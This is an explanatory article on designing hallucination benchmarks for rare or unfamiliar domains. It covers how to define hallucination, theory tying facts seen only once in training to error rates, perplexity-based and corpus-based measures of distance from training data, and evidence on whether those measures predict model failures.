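# Hallucination benchmarks for unfamiliar domains: choosing the domains, writing the questions and scoring abstention

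## Why test for hallucination far from a model's training data?

A hallucination benchmark is a set of questions for measuring how often a language model presents false or unsupported statements as fact. Most benchmarks cover subjects that are common in models' training data. A benchmark for unfamiliar domains covers subjects that are rare or absent there, to measure how a model responds when it has learned little about the subject.

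Almost any current model will correctly say that the Neckar runs through Heidelberg, since guidebooks, encyclopedias and travel blogs all repeat the fact. If asked about a town of two thousand people whose river appears on a county map and in the minutes of a few council meetings, the model may name the right river, name a wrong one, or say that it doesn't know. Researchers call this last response abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer. Someone who wants to fish there would much rather get "I don't know" than the wrong river, yet a plain accuracy score counts both as failures.

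If a model names the wrong river for the small town, its answer will probably still sound plausible. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), about 40% to 70% of models' wrong answers named something better known than the correct answer, such as a famous film director in place of an obscure one. The equivalent mistake for the town would be to name a larger river in the same region.

Models often fail to abstain even when they have no basis for an answer. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude offered the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and no chatbot said it did not know or asked for more context.

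### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers disagree about what counts as hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it relative to the material a model had access to and distinguishes two kinds. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the user's input neither supports nor refutes it. The paper's example is a model that describes the unique collections of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's input. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town and asks where the document says they took place, the answer "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination even though it is true. Questions about obscure towns usually come with no document attached, so a benchmark for unfamiliar domains mostly tests for extrinsic hallucination.

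Under this definition, some false answers are not hallucinations. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 might give Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. Bang and colleagues call that a failure of factuality, since the answer is consistent with the training data. The distinction is sound but hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data. A benchmark can avoid most of this difficulty by asking about facts that have not changed for years. False answers then count as hallucinations under nearly any definition, unless the training data contained the same mistake.

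The training distribution is the mix of text, subjects and styles that a model learned from. Distribution shift is a difference between that mix and the material used to test the model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, writes it as p_train ≠ p_test. For language models, another survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), lists differences in the language of the input, its domain and the task.

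Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. She can be well calibrated without being a very good forecaster, as long as she judges her own reliability correctly. Likewise, a model could answer few questions correctly in an unfamiliar domain and remain well calibrated, provided its confidence fell along with its accuracy.

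### Why facts that appear only once are risky

The best-developed argument that rare facts cause hallucination concerns base models, which have been pretrained to predict the next word across a huge body of text but not yet tuned into assistants. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the Nature paper with the PGGB example, shows that the share of facts that appear exactly once in training sets a lower bound on a base model's error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

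The number of facts seen once matters because it estimates how many the model never saw, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If one record in five in a large pile of obituaries and notices is about a person who appears nowhere else in the pile, the next record has roughly a one in five chance of being about someone new. The model can't recall that person's birthday or work it out from a pattern. But a base model imitates its training text, which gives dates, so it gives a date too, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

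The proof relates writing to the simpler task of judging whether statements are valid. The judge sees a stream of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and labels each one valid or invalid. A language model can serve as the judge if a statement is labelled valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a threshold (one divided by the number of possible errors). Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least twice its error rate when it judges, minus some corrections that are usually small. No judge can do better than a coin toss on a birthday that was not in the training data, so the model must also make errors when it writes such birthdays.

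For arbitrary facts, the resulting bound holds with probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that are the only one to answer their question. The smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question is m, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The corrections matter when N is small. If s is 20%, the minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with a hundred million, before subtracting anything for δ. This bound is close to the highest that could be proved, since Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model whose error rate barely exceeds s.

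The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the questions put to the model come from the same distribution as those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. A benchmark for unfamiliar domains deliberately violates the last one by using questions that the training data underrepresents. The theorem gives a reason to expect more errors on such questions, but not an estimate of how many.

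The facts must also be arbitrary, meaning that each correct answer is random and independent of the others. Birthdays come close, but English plurals don't, because a model can learn the rule and apply it to words that were not in its training data. Obscure domains contain both kinds of fact, and the argument covers only the arbitrary ones.

Finally, δ must be small, and a model with a large δ need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Its δ would be large, because it would abstain where its training text would have supplied an answer. "Calibration" has a narrower meaning in the theorem than in the forecaster example. Here, δ compares the probability that the model and the training text each give to one set of likely statements.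 A finished assistant can have a large δ even if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The theorem does not rule out teaching a model to abstain in later training, though tests that reward guessing discourage abstaining.

Later theory has mostly strengthened the argument. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier form of the bound, by Kalai and Vempala, under weaker assumptions about how probable each fact is. It proves that enough data would still not cure hallucination in a model that produces statements beyond those it has seen. With high probability, such a model must hallucinate at a rate comparable to the rate at which it produces these new statements, even though the original lower bound can fall to zero under the weaker assumptions as the training data grows. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and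 Kearns in which the amount of novelty in the training data drove hallucination as the theory predicts.

Rarity does not explain every hallucination. Books and articles tend to be mentioned many times, on authors' web pages and in other people's reference lists, yet invented references have been a notorious problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how neural networks store such details. Medical coding, in which a model has to match a phrase in a patient's record to a code in a standard list of clinical concepts, provides more direct evidence against the rarity explanation. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) estimated how common each concept is from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and compared this with how often models invented a code for it. The correlation was −0.04, close to zero. Discharge summaries may be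 a poor guide to what models read in training, and the code for a common illness may itself be rare in ordinary text. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a rare topic is also one likely to produce a hallucination.

Evidence about places fits the theory better. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, used nearly a million queries to ask five models for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of five US cities. On average, 31.1% of the restaurants the models named matched no real local establishment. The share was higher in neighbourhoods with fewer recorded visits and fewer Yelp reviews. It was also higher in richer neighbourhoods, other things equal, perhaps because these have more small places that residents know well but that are little discussed online. When the models could choose from a list of 100 real venues,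 they invented almost none, so missing information looks like the main cause. Newer models did better but still invented restaurants: 24.3% of GPT-6 Luna's were invented, against 35.2% of GPT-4o-mini's. Web search significantly reduced GPT-6 Luna's share in only two of the five cities.

### Why tests on familiar subjects can mislead

A model may score well on a familiar subject because it has memorized the test. Models learn from text gathered across the web, which includes published benchmarks. Bang and colleagues concluded that TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions about popular misconceptions, no longer separated models well because it had entered their training data. The overlap between test sets and training data tends to grow with model size, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026).

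Even a test that no model has seen can be too easy if its subjects are familiar. Badhe and colleagues, who surveyed research on rare knowledge, note that standard benchmarks draw heavily on human exams and on trivia from Wikipedia. Local histories, indigenous botanical knowledge and niche technical specifications rarely appear. Their clearest example is law. GPT-4, a model from 2023, reportedly scored in the 90th percentile on the US bar exam, but audits found that such models often invented citations for obscure or local jurisdictions. The exam score was therefore a poor guide to the risk of invented citations in a county court.

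This matters because people do not ask only about Heidelberg. Chen and colleagues observe that people use chatbots to plan trips and explore neighbourhoods they know little about. Jung and Gonen (2026) add in *PhantomBench* that real queries often contain vague or ambiguous concepts, and some that do not exist. Users are also least able to catch mistakes in these cases. A resident of Heidelberg would notice if a chatbot put the town on the Rhine, but someone who asks about an unfamiliar town usually does not know the answer.

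### What an unfamiliar domain changes

"Far from the training data" can mean at least three things, and a benchmark that runs them together will be hard to interpret.

The style of a text may be unfamiliar even when its content is ordinary. Badhe and colleagues describe the ReDial benchmark, on which models often failed reasoning tasks in African American Vernacular English that they solved reliably in standardised English. Much smaller changes can also lower accuracy. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), one such change was replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign in a task about prices, where the currency had no bearing on the answer.

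The facts may be rare even when the style is ordinary. "Which river runs through the town?" is plainly worded, and rewording it won't help a model that never saw the river's name in training. The argument about facts seen once applies most directly to this kind of change.

The domain may also call for unfamiliar reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tested two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, on artificial tasks that required a set number of steps. Both were perfect at two steps, the number they had been trained on, and failed almost entirely at other numbers. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the size of the drop may not carry over to larger ones. Even so, missing facts did not cause the failure, and a table of correct and incorrect answers would not reveal that.

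Questions from real domains are often unfamiliar in several ways at once. A question about medieval land tenure may use odd vocabulary, depend on a charter that few people have transcribed, and require a conversion between obsolete units. If the model gets it wrong, we can't tell which difficulty caused the error. Benchmark writers can separate the difficulties by varying one at a time where possible, for instance by asking for the same obscure fact in plain English and in the field's own terms.

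To build such a benchmark, researchers first measure how far candidate domains are from the training data, often using perplexity (roughly, how poorly a model predicts a text), and choose domains at several distances. They then write answerable, ambiguous and unanswerable questions for each domain, establish the answers, and score accuracy, abstention and calibration together at increasing distances. Published work exists on each step, but no published benchmark appears to combine them all.

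## How can distance from the training data be measured?

Since outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data, they usually estimate a domain's distance from it with perplexity. A model learns by predicting its training data, so its perplexity should be higher on kinds of text that are rare in that data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* using OLMo, an open model whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. A statement's perplexity under OLMo correlated strongly with how often its word sequences occur in Dolma.

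### Perplexity and bits per byte

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The perplexity of a text with N tokens is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁) )

where P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. The arithmetic is easier in bits. A token with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, and perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token.

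Suppose a model splits the phrase "an old mill weir" into four tokens and assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25. (Real probabilities would be much lower.) These probabilities correspond to 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, a total of 8 bits and an average of 2, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Suppose another model splits the phrase into eight tokens but gives it the same probability, so the total is still 8 bits. The average falls to 1 bit per token and the perplexity to 2. That is half the first model's perplexity, only because the second model's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) makes smaller pieces. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes this as a bias against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

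The standard repair is to divide by something that belongs to the text itself. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) gives the principle: the amount of information in a text is the same however one cuts it up. Bits per byte therefore divides the total number of bits by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = total bits / bytes = (tokens per byte) × (bits per token)

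"An old mill weir" is 16 bytes long, counting spaces. Four tokens at 2 bits each give 4/16 × 2 = 0.5 bits per byte, and eight tokens at 1 bit each give 8/16 × 1 = 0.5. Another option is to divide by the number of words, which *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists alongside bits per byte.

Bits per byte is useful even when a single model measures every domain. Tokenizers tend to break rare names into several pieces, and the later pieces are easy to predict once the model has seen the first. Perplexity per token may therefore make a domain full of odd place names look more familiar than it is. Bits per byte is harder to compare across languages, because a Russian letter takes two bytes in UTF-8 and an English letter takes one. Comparing domains within one language is safest.

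Bits per byte is not entirely independent of the tokenizer, although many papers say it is. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) applied it to untrained models that gave every token in their vocabulary the same probability. These models should all have scored the same, but on English web text a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best. A larger vocabulary splits a text into fewer tokens, but each token takes more bits to encode, and the two effects do not cancel. At a vocabulary of 200,000, two ways of building the vocabulary differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training. Comparing bits per byte between models is therefore risky. Ranking several domains under one model is safer because the tokenizer stays the same, although text similar to that used to build its vocabulary still has an advantage.

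Frequent strings can also dominate averages such as perplexity and bits per byte, as *Paloma* (2023) points out. In a guide to obscure villages, the ordinary words between the names could hide how unfamiliar the names are. *Paloma* offers the alternative of averaging over all occurrences of particular strings, and a benchmark writer could do this for the names alone. *TuneAhead* (2026), which uses perplexity to predict how well a model will learn from a new dataset, records the standard deviation of the token losses as well as their mean. A large spread would help to distinguish a domain of boilerplate with occasional rare names from one that is moderately hard throughout.

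### Which text to measure

A domain's perplexity could mean the perplexity of its documents, of the test questions, of the names in them or of the model's answers. These values can differ a lot.

Documents give the broadest measure of distance, since a few hundred pages of parish records contain the domain's vocabulary, style and many of its facts. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained models only on educational web pages, then measured perplexity on unseen pages of that kind and on 11 other collections, including legal, biomedical and mathematical text. Their largest model, with the most training, had a perplexity of 6.8 on the familiar kind of page and an average of 10.1 on the other collections. Their smallest model, with the least training, had perplexities of 21.2 and 39.8. Perplexity was higher on the other collections for both models, but the smallest model's perplexity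 on familiar pages was higher than the largest model's average on unfamiliar text. A perplexity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it.

The perplexity of a question depends heavily on its wording. Haller and colleagues added typos to statements or rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, which raised perplexity without changing the facts. "Which river runs through the town?" is easy to predict whether or not the model knows the river. Question perplexity is a reasonable way to check that the questions in two domains have similarly plain wording, but a poor guide to how rare the answers are.

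The perplexity of just a name is a closer measure of how rare a fact is. For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) collected 7,917 entities, including people, places and products, from real conversations with chatbots. They estimated how rare each one was from the perplexity of its name alone under the open model Llama 3 8B. Most values lay between 0 and 5,000, with a long tail reaching about 10,000.

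Such values are high partly because the model has no context when it predicts the first token. This makes perplexity misleading when names differ in length. Suppose one name is a single token of 12 bits, and another has three tokens of 12, 3 and 3 bits. The longer name is 64 times less probable, at 18 bits against 12. But it averages only 6 bits per token, so its perplexity is 64, compared with 4,096 for the shorter name. Total bits would rank these two names correctly, though they penalise long names in general. Neither measure is reliable for codes and technical labels. The name of the enzyme HindIII, one of the entities in *WildHallucinations*, is hard to predict without context, but molecular biologists write about it often.

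Researchers can measure how far documents, questions and names are from the training data before they test any model, and can use the results to select material. They can measure a model's answers only after asking it the questions. Choosing questions by the perplexity of those answers would also be circular, because the model's own uncertainty would determine which questions test how well it handles uncertainty.

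The perplexity of an answer also combines uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. Schaeffer and Koyejo separate the two for multiple-choice questions by splitting the correct answer's surprisal (its negative log probability, in bits) into three parts: giving one of the listed options at all, choosing the right one, and spelling it out. On MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, a correct answer had a surprisal of about 135 bits for one of their untrained models. Giving one of the options accounted for 95.5 of these bits, and choosing between them for only 40.

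### Comparing a domain with a training corpus

If the training corpus or a similar one is public, the simplest method is to count how often n-grams appear in it, which doesn't require a model's predictions. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, so the name of a town might be a 2-gram and "the river Neckar runs through" roughly a 5-gram. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that counts n-grams of any length in four open corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4), which together hold 5 trillion tokens.

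The engine relies on a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and the engine counts them by finding the first and the last, which takes under 20 milliseconds on average. It can also retrieve documents that contain several phrases at once, so a benchmark writer can look for pages that mention both the town and its river. A pair that occurs together on only one page is close to a fact seen once in the theorem of Kalai and colleagues.

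Counting how often a name appears in the training data requires access to the corpus, and it matches only the exact string. It misses pages that give a river's name in another spelling or language, or that call it "the stream behind the church". It also overcounts names that many things share, so a little-known village called Newport would appear to be famous.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares whole vocabularies instead of single phrases. If P(w) is the share of a word w in the domain and Q(w) its share in the training corpus, then

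D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) × log₂( P(w) / Q(w) )

In a hypothetical language with only two words, "river" and "weir", each word makes up half of the domain's text, while "river" makes up 90% of the training corpus and "weir" 10%. The divergence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), or about −0.42 + 1.16 = 0.74 bits per word. This is how many extra bits per word, on average, it takes to encode the domain's text with a code designed for the training corpus. Swapping the two texts gives 0.53, so the direction of the comparison matters. If "weir" never occurred in the training corpus, the divergence would be infinite.

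Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, avoid the infinity by treating a word that is missing from the corpus as if it occurred once. They count whole words so that the tokenizer doesn't affect the result. Their measure is cross-entropy, which is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the benchmark's own words. In the two-word example, the domain's entropy is 1 bit, so the cross-entropy is 1.74 bits. They compare several training corpora against one benchmark at a time, so the entropy is constant and doesn't affect the comparison. KL divergence is better for comparing several domains against one corpus, because cross-entropy makes a domain with a varied vocabulary look more distant than it is.

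Word frequencies don't capture order or meaning. If someone shuffled the rivers in a county guide so that every town had the wrong one, the divergence would not change.

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduces a measure of the same name that is meant to reflect meaning more closely. It was designed to compare machine-written text with human text, but it works on any two collections. A language model first turns each sample into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. An algorithm then sorts the samples from both collections into clusters, and a histogram for each collection records how many of its samples fell into each cluster. MAUVE compares each histogram with mixtures of the two using KL divergence, which stays finite because any cluster that appears in one collection also appears in the mixtures. The score lies between 0 and 1, and 1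 means that the histograms are identical.

MAUVE needs a lot of text. Pillutla and colleagues generated 5,000 samples for each of their tasks, and an obscure domain may not have that many documents.

One can also use the embeddings directly to measure how close each test item is to the training documents. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023) compared each test item with every document in the corpora C4 and the Pile, and recorded its similarity to the nearest document and its average similarity to the nearest thousand. This takes a lot of computation, and the result may depend on the embedding model. *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2023) compared four measures of distance between datasets but used three kinds of embedding, so it is hard to tell how much of the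 difference in results came from the measures rather than the embeddings.

Embedding distance can show that a topic is unfamiliar, but it will often miss a rare fact within a familiar topic. For example, "The Neckar runs through Heidelberg" and a sentence of the same form about an unknown stream and village will probably have similar embeddings, because both are about a river in a town.

Yauney and colleagues found that these methods did not agree. They ranked a set of benchmark tasks by distance from the Pile using each method and correlated the rankings. KL divergence and perplexity should both rise with distance, but the correlation between them was −0.11. The strongest correlation, between perplexity and the similarity of the nearest document, was −0.55, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Those tests had limited power, and the tasks may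 all have been fairly close to the Pile. Still, a researcher cannot assume that the easiest method will rank tasks the same way as the others.

The choice of measure should depend on which kind of unfamiliarity the benchmark is meant to vary. Document perplexity and KL divergence respond strongly to style and vocabulary. Counting how often a name appears, alone or with the answer, is better suited to rare facts. None of these methods measures whether a question requires an unfamiliar kind of reasoning.

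### Telling the unfamiliar from the unpredictable

A text can have high perplexity for reasons unrelated to the training data. A list of random serial numbers takes about 3.3 bits per digit to encode under any model, no matter how many such lists were in its training data.

With real data the two causes are easy to confuse. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark for writing software tests, reports that existing Ruby test code had perplexities of about 27 to 33, compared with 3.5 to 6 for Go, Rust, PHP and Julia. It attributes this to the models having seen much less Ruby test code. That may be right, but Julia had low perplexity despite being a far less common language than Ruby. Ruby tests may contain more free text, or the tokenizers may split them differently.

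The mathematics suggests a way out. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, set out the standard division of a model's average loss, which is its cost per token:

loss = irreducible part + reducible part

The irreducible part of the loss comes from the randomness of the text itself and is the same for every model. The reducible part is the KL divergence between the true next-token probabilities and the model's, and it shrinks as the model learns. Subtracting one model's loss from another's on the same text cancels the irreducible part. Relative perplexity does this with a general model and a specialist trained on the domain. Where the specialist does much better, the text contains learnable patterns that the general model has not learned. On serial numbers the difference should be close to zero.

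Figures from *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) show how much this can change a ranking. The paper gives the perplexity of four kinds of text under a general model and under models specialised by further training on part of the data. The last column here converts the difference into bits.

| Text | General model | Specialised model | Difference (bits per token) |
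|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (ArXiv) | 11.01 | 9.92 | 0.15 |
| Maths exercises (DM Math) | 8.14 | 7.81 | 0.06 |
| Court opinions (FreeLaw) | 5.76 | 4.85 | 0.25 |
| Code (GitHub) | 3.74 | 3.42 | 0.13 |

The maths exercises look more distant than the court opinions when distance is measured by raw perplexity. But the court opinions rank as the most distant and the exercises as the least when it is measured by how much specialised training lowers perplexity. This makes sense because a computer program filled the exercises with random numbers, which specialised training can't make predictable.

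Moore and Lewis used the same subtraction in 2010 to pick training sentences that resembled a target domain. *Data Selection with Cluster-Based Language Difference Models and Cynical Selection* (2019) calls their approach the standard method. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a similar correction in methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data.

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) tested whether a model trained on pictures of clothing could be used to detect pictures of handwritten digits by their low probability. The model gave the digits higher probabilities than the clothes, because the digit pictures have more plain black background, which is easy to predict. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, raw probability scored 0.091 at telling the two apart. Dividing it by the probability from a second model, to cancel the effect of the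 background, raised the score to 0.996.

If no specialist exists, a larger general model can sometimes stand in for one. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, illustrate the approach with Vänern, a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a model that is uncertain there lacks knowledge, but "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, so any model should be uncertain. They looked for places where a small model was uncertain and a large one was confident, and these tended to be dates, people and technical terms. The weakness, as they acknowledge, is that the large model has gaps too. Where neither model has learned the fact, the text looks inherently unpredictable.

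Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Local*, apply the comparison to hallucination itself. They imagine a room of people from different countries who hear that the last Habsburg king of Spain was Philip II. Most find it plausible, but the Spaniard remembers Charles II. The method replaces these people with models that each specialise in one language. Another model judges how relevant each specialist is to the question, and these weights produce a "local" perplexity and a "foreign" one for every word of the answer. The score for a word is

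β × KL(local ‖ foreign) + (1 − β) × average perplexity

with β tuned to 0.496, so that the two parts count about equally. Perplexities from different models are not on the same scale, so Creo and colleagues first standardise each model's values using the words of the question, which they assume to be free of hallucinations. In their example the correct name, "Charles", has a fairly high perplexity, and a method that relied on perplexity alone might flag it as an error. But the Spanish specialist finds it no harder than the others do. With "Philip", the Spanish specialist's perplexity is clearly higher.

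Across 14 languages, *Ask a Local* scored about 0.3 for overlap between the words it flagged and those human annotators had marked, where 1 is perfect. Marking every word as a hallucination scores about the same, and the best competing methods reach about 0.6. Creo and colleagues also say that their method cannot detect obscure assertions. *Ask a Local* looks for errors in finished answers, on the basis that false statements should be harder for the specialist to predict than for the others. To measure a domain's distance, one would instead look for genuine text that the specialist predicts more easily than the others do.

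A relative perplexity score near zero is also hard to interpret when choosing domains. It can mean that the general model already knows the domain, that the text is random, or that the specialist model learned very little. Axelrod (2017) observed in *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* that every sentence scores zero if the general and specialist corpora come from the same distribution.

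The other limit is that relative perplexity largely misses the arbitrary, one-off facts emphasised in the theory of hallucination. The specialist model has to be tested on documents it did not train on, since otherwise it could memorise even the serial numbers. But a specialist in parish records can't predict a birthday in a register it has never seen any better than the general model can, so the subtraction removes the birthday just as it removes a serial number. Relative perplexity does pick up a domain's vocabulary, conventions and recurring facts, but counting names is better for one-off facts.

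### When the tested model is closed

All the perplexity measures require token probabilities. If the company behind a model does not provide them, researchers have to use a reference model, an open model whose token probabilities stand in for those of the model under test. Zhao and colleagues used Llama 3 8B this way to estimate the rarity of entities for all 15 systems they tested, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

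Using a single reference model is less reliable than using several. The researchers rank the candidate domains by bits per byte under each model and report how well the rankings agree, for instance with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. With five domains, swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.9. If medieval charters rank nearest under one model and farthest under another, the correlation falls to 0 even though the other four domains are in the same order. Each domain's rank under each model is therefore worth publishing alongside the correlation, so that readers can see which domains the models disagree on.

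The models in the ensemble should have been trained separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied groups of models that shared the first part of their training and were then trained separately, and found that models disagreed less the longer they had trained together. Agreement between two models from the same family is therefore weak evidence that a domain is familiar. Some disagreement is normal on text that is very different from ordinary prose. In the same study, models differed more on chess games, chemical formulas, sheet music in text form and computer-checked proofs than on web pages.

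The panel can agree and still be wrong about the closed model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that a group's disagreement reveals only part of what its members fail to capture, because errors they all share do not cause disagreement.

The tested model's training data also differs from the reference model's, and different cutoff dates alone can cause this. In *WildHallucinations*, the training data ended in March 2023 for Llama 3 8B, the reference model, in September 2021 for GPT-3.5 and in November 2023 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A company founded in 2022 could therefore appear in the reference model's training data but not in GPT-3.5's, and one founded in the summer of 2023 could appear only in Gemini's. Benchmark writers can avoid most of this problem by choosing subjects that were already well documented, or already obscure, years before any of the cutoffs.

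Private training data is harder to account for. If a company has licensed an archive of local newspapers that no open corpus contains, every reference model in the panel may rank small-town history as remote even though the company's training data covers it. Researchers who use a panel should therefore describe their result as distance from the named reference models' training data, and treat it as an assumption that the result applies to a closed model.

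## Does perplexity predict where models fail?

Perplexity helps in choosing test domains only if models do worse where it is high. They generally do when the questions are all of one kind, such as requests for facts about better-known and lesser-known people. Across different kinds of task, the link largely disappears because some tasks in ordinary language are harder than others in strange language.

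### Familiar facts in unfamiliar wording

One way to test the link is to keep the facts and change only the wording. Haller and colleagues took true and false statements from four datasets and made them look less and less like ordinary text. They added up to five typos, inserted stray punctuation more and more often, and rearranged the words into Yoda's word order. They also negated the statements and translated them into French and Spanish. A reader who knew the facts and the languages could still tell which statements were true.

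Haller and colleagues then measured how well ten open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, separated the true statements from the false ones. They mostly used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. If a probe can sort the statements correctly, that activity contains the information needed to sort them. They also used P(True), a method in which they asked the model whether a statement was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "correct". They scored each method by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. They trained new probes for every altered version of a dataset, so a lower score could not simply mean that the probe had been trained only on unaltered text.

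With Llama 3.1 8B, every method scored at least 0.96 on simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals. The scores fell as the average perplexity of the statements rose, and the probe scores also fell with rising perplexity on the other three datasets. The decline was about as steep for exam questions that the model had answered correctly in the ordinary test. A correct answer to a normally worded question therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will recognise the same fact in an odder form.

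Higher perplexity usually came with some decline, but the size of the decline varied greatly between models and also depended on how it was measured. On the simple statements, the slope for one kind of probe was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.07, nearly flat, for Gemma 3 4B. When measured by P(True), however, the 70B model declined less than the 3B and 8B versions.

The argument also depends on perplexity being a fair stand-in for rarity in the training data, and there is little direct evidence that it is. Haller and colleagues found a correlation of −0.69 between perplexity and how often a statement's word sequences occur in Dolma, but they calculated it from only 12 averages, one for each version of a single dataset, using a single model. With so few points, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.2 and −0.9. Their figures for the 57 subjects in MMLU are more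 reassuring, and give a correlation of about −0.6 between perplexity and the same kind of count.

Translation was the exception. It lowered the probe scores more than the other changes did, without measurably raising perplexity. One likely explanation is that the models' training data contained plenty of French and Spanish but stated these particular facts mostly in English. If so, perplexity was a fair guide to how familiar the language was but a poor guide to whether the model could use the fact in that language. Negation produced a smaller mismatch of the same kind, noticeably lowering P(True) without changing perplexity or the probe scores.

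### Rare names and rare answers

A benchmark about obscure towns depends more on rare facts than on matters of style such as typos and word order, and *WildHallucinations* provides the most direct test of perplexity on such facts. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to pick out proper nouns from a million chatbot conversations and remove names with several meanings. They then gathered up to ten web pages about each remaining entity and asked every model to write a paragraph about it. A program split each paragraph into single claims and checked them against the web pages.

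To study rarity, they sorted the 7,917 entities into six bands by the perplexity of the name under Llama 3 8B, with perplexity roughly ten times higher in each band than in the one below. Among the eight models they compared this way, those that answered from memory, large and small, did significantly worse on rarer names. Mixtral 8x22B and Claude 3 Opus dropped the most. Models that could search the web were less affected. They worded the question identically for every entity, so the pattern suggests missing knowledge rather than an effect of the wording.

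It is less clear how much of the drop was hallucination. A paragraph scored 1 if every claim in it was correct, and 0 if any claim was wrong or the model declined to answer. Claude 3 Opus declined for about 16% of the entities. If most of those were obscure, part of its drop came from abstention. The checking program also made mistakes. In a sample of claims it marked as unsupported, between 19% and 26% were not errors by the model. These false alarms may be more common for obscure entities, since there is less on the web to check a claim against.

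The models in *WildHallucinations* date from 2024 or earlier, and most of their training data is private. *NanoKnow* (2026) can check training data directly because it uses nanochat, a small model trained on the public corpus FineWeb-Edu. It groups questions by how many training documents contain the answer, with groups ranging from 1–5 documents to more than 50. When nanochat answered from memory, it was more than twice as accurate on the most common group as on the rarest. Accuracy also tended to rise with frequency when the model had a supporting text to read, so having the right document does not entirely remove the disadvantage of an unfamiliar fact.

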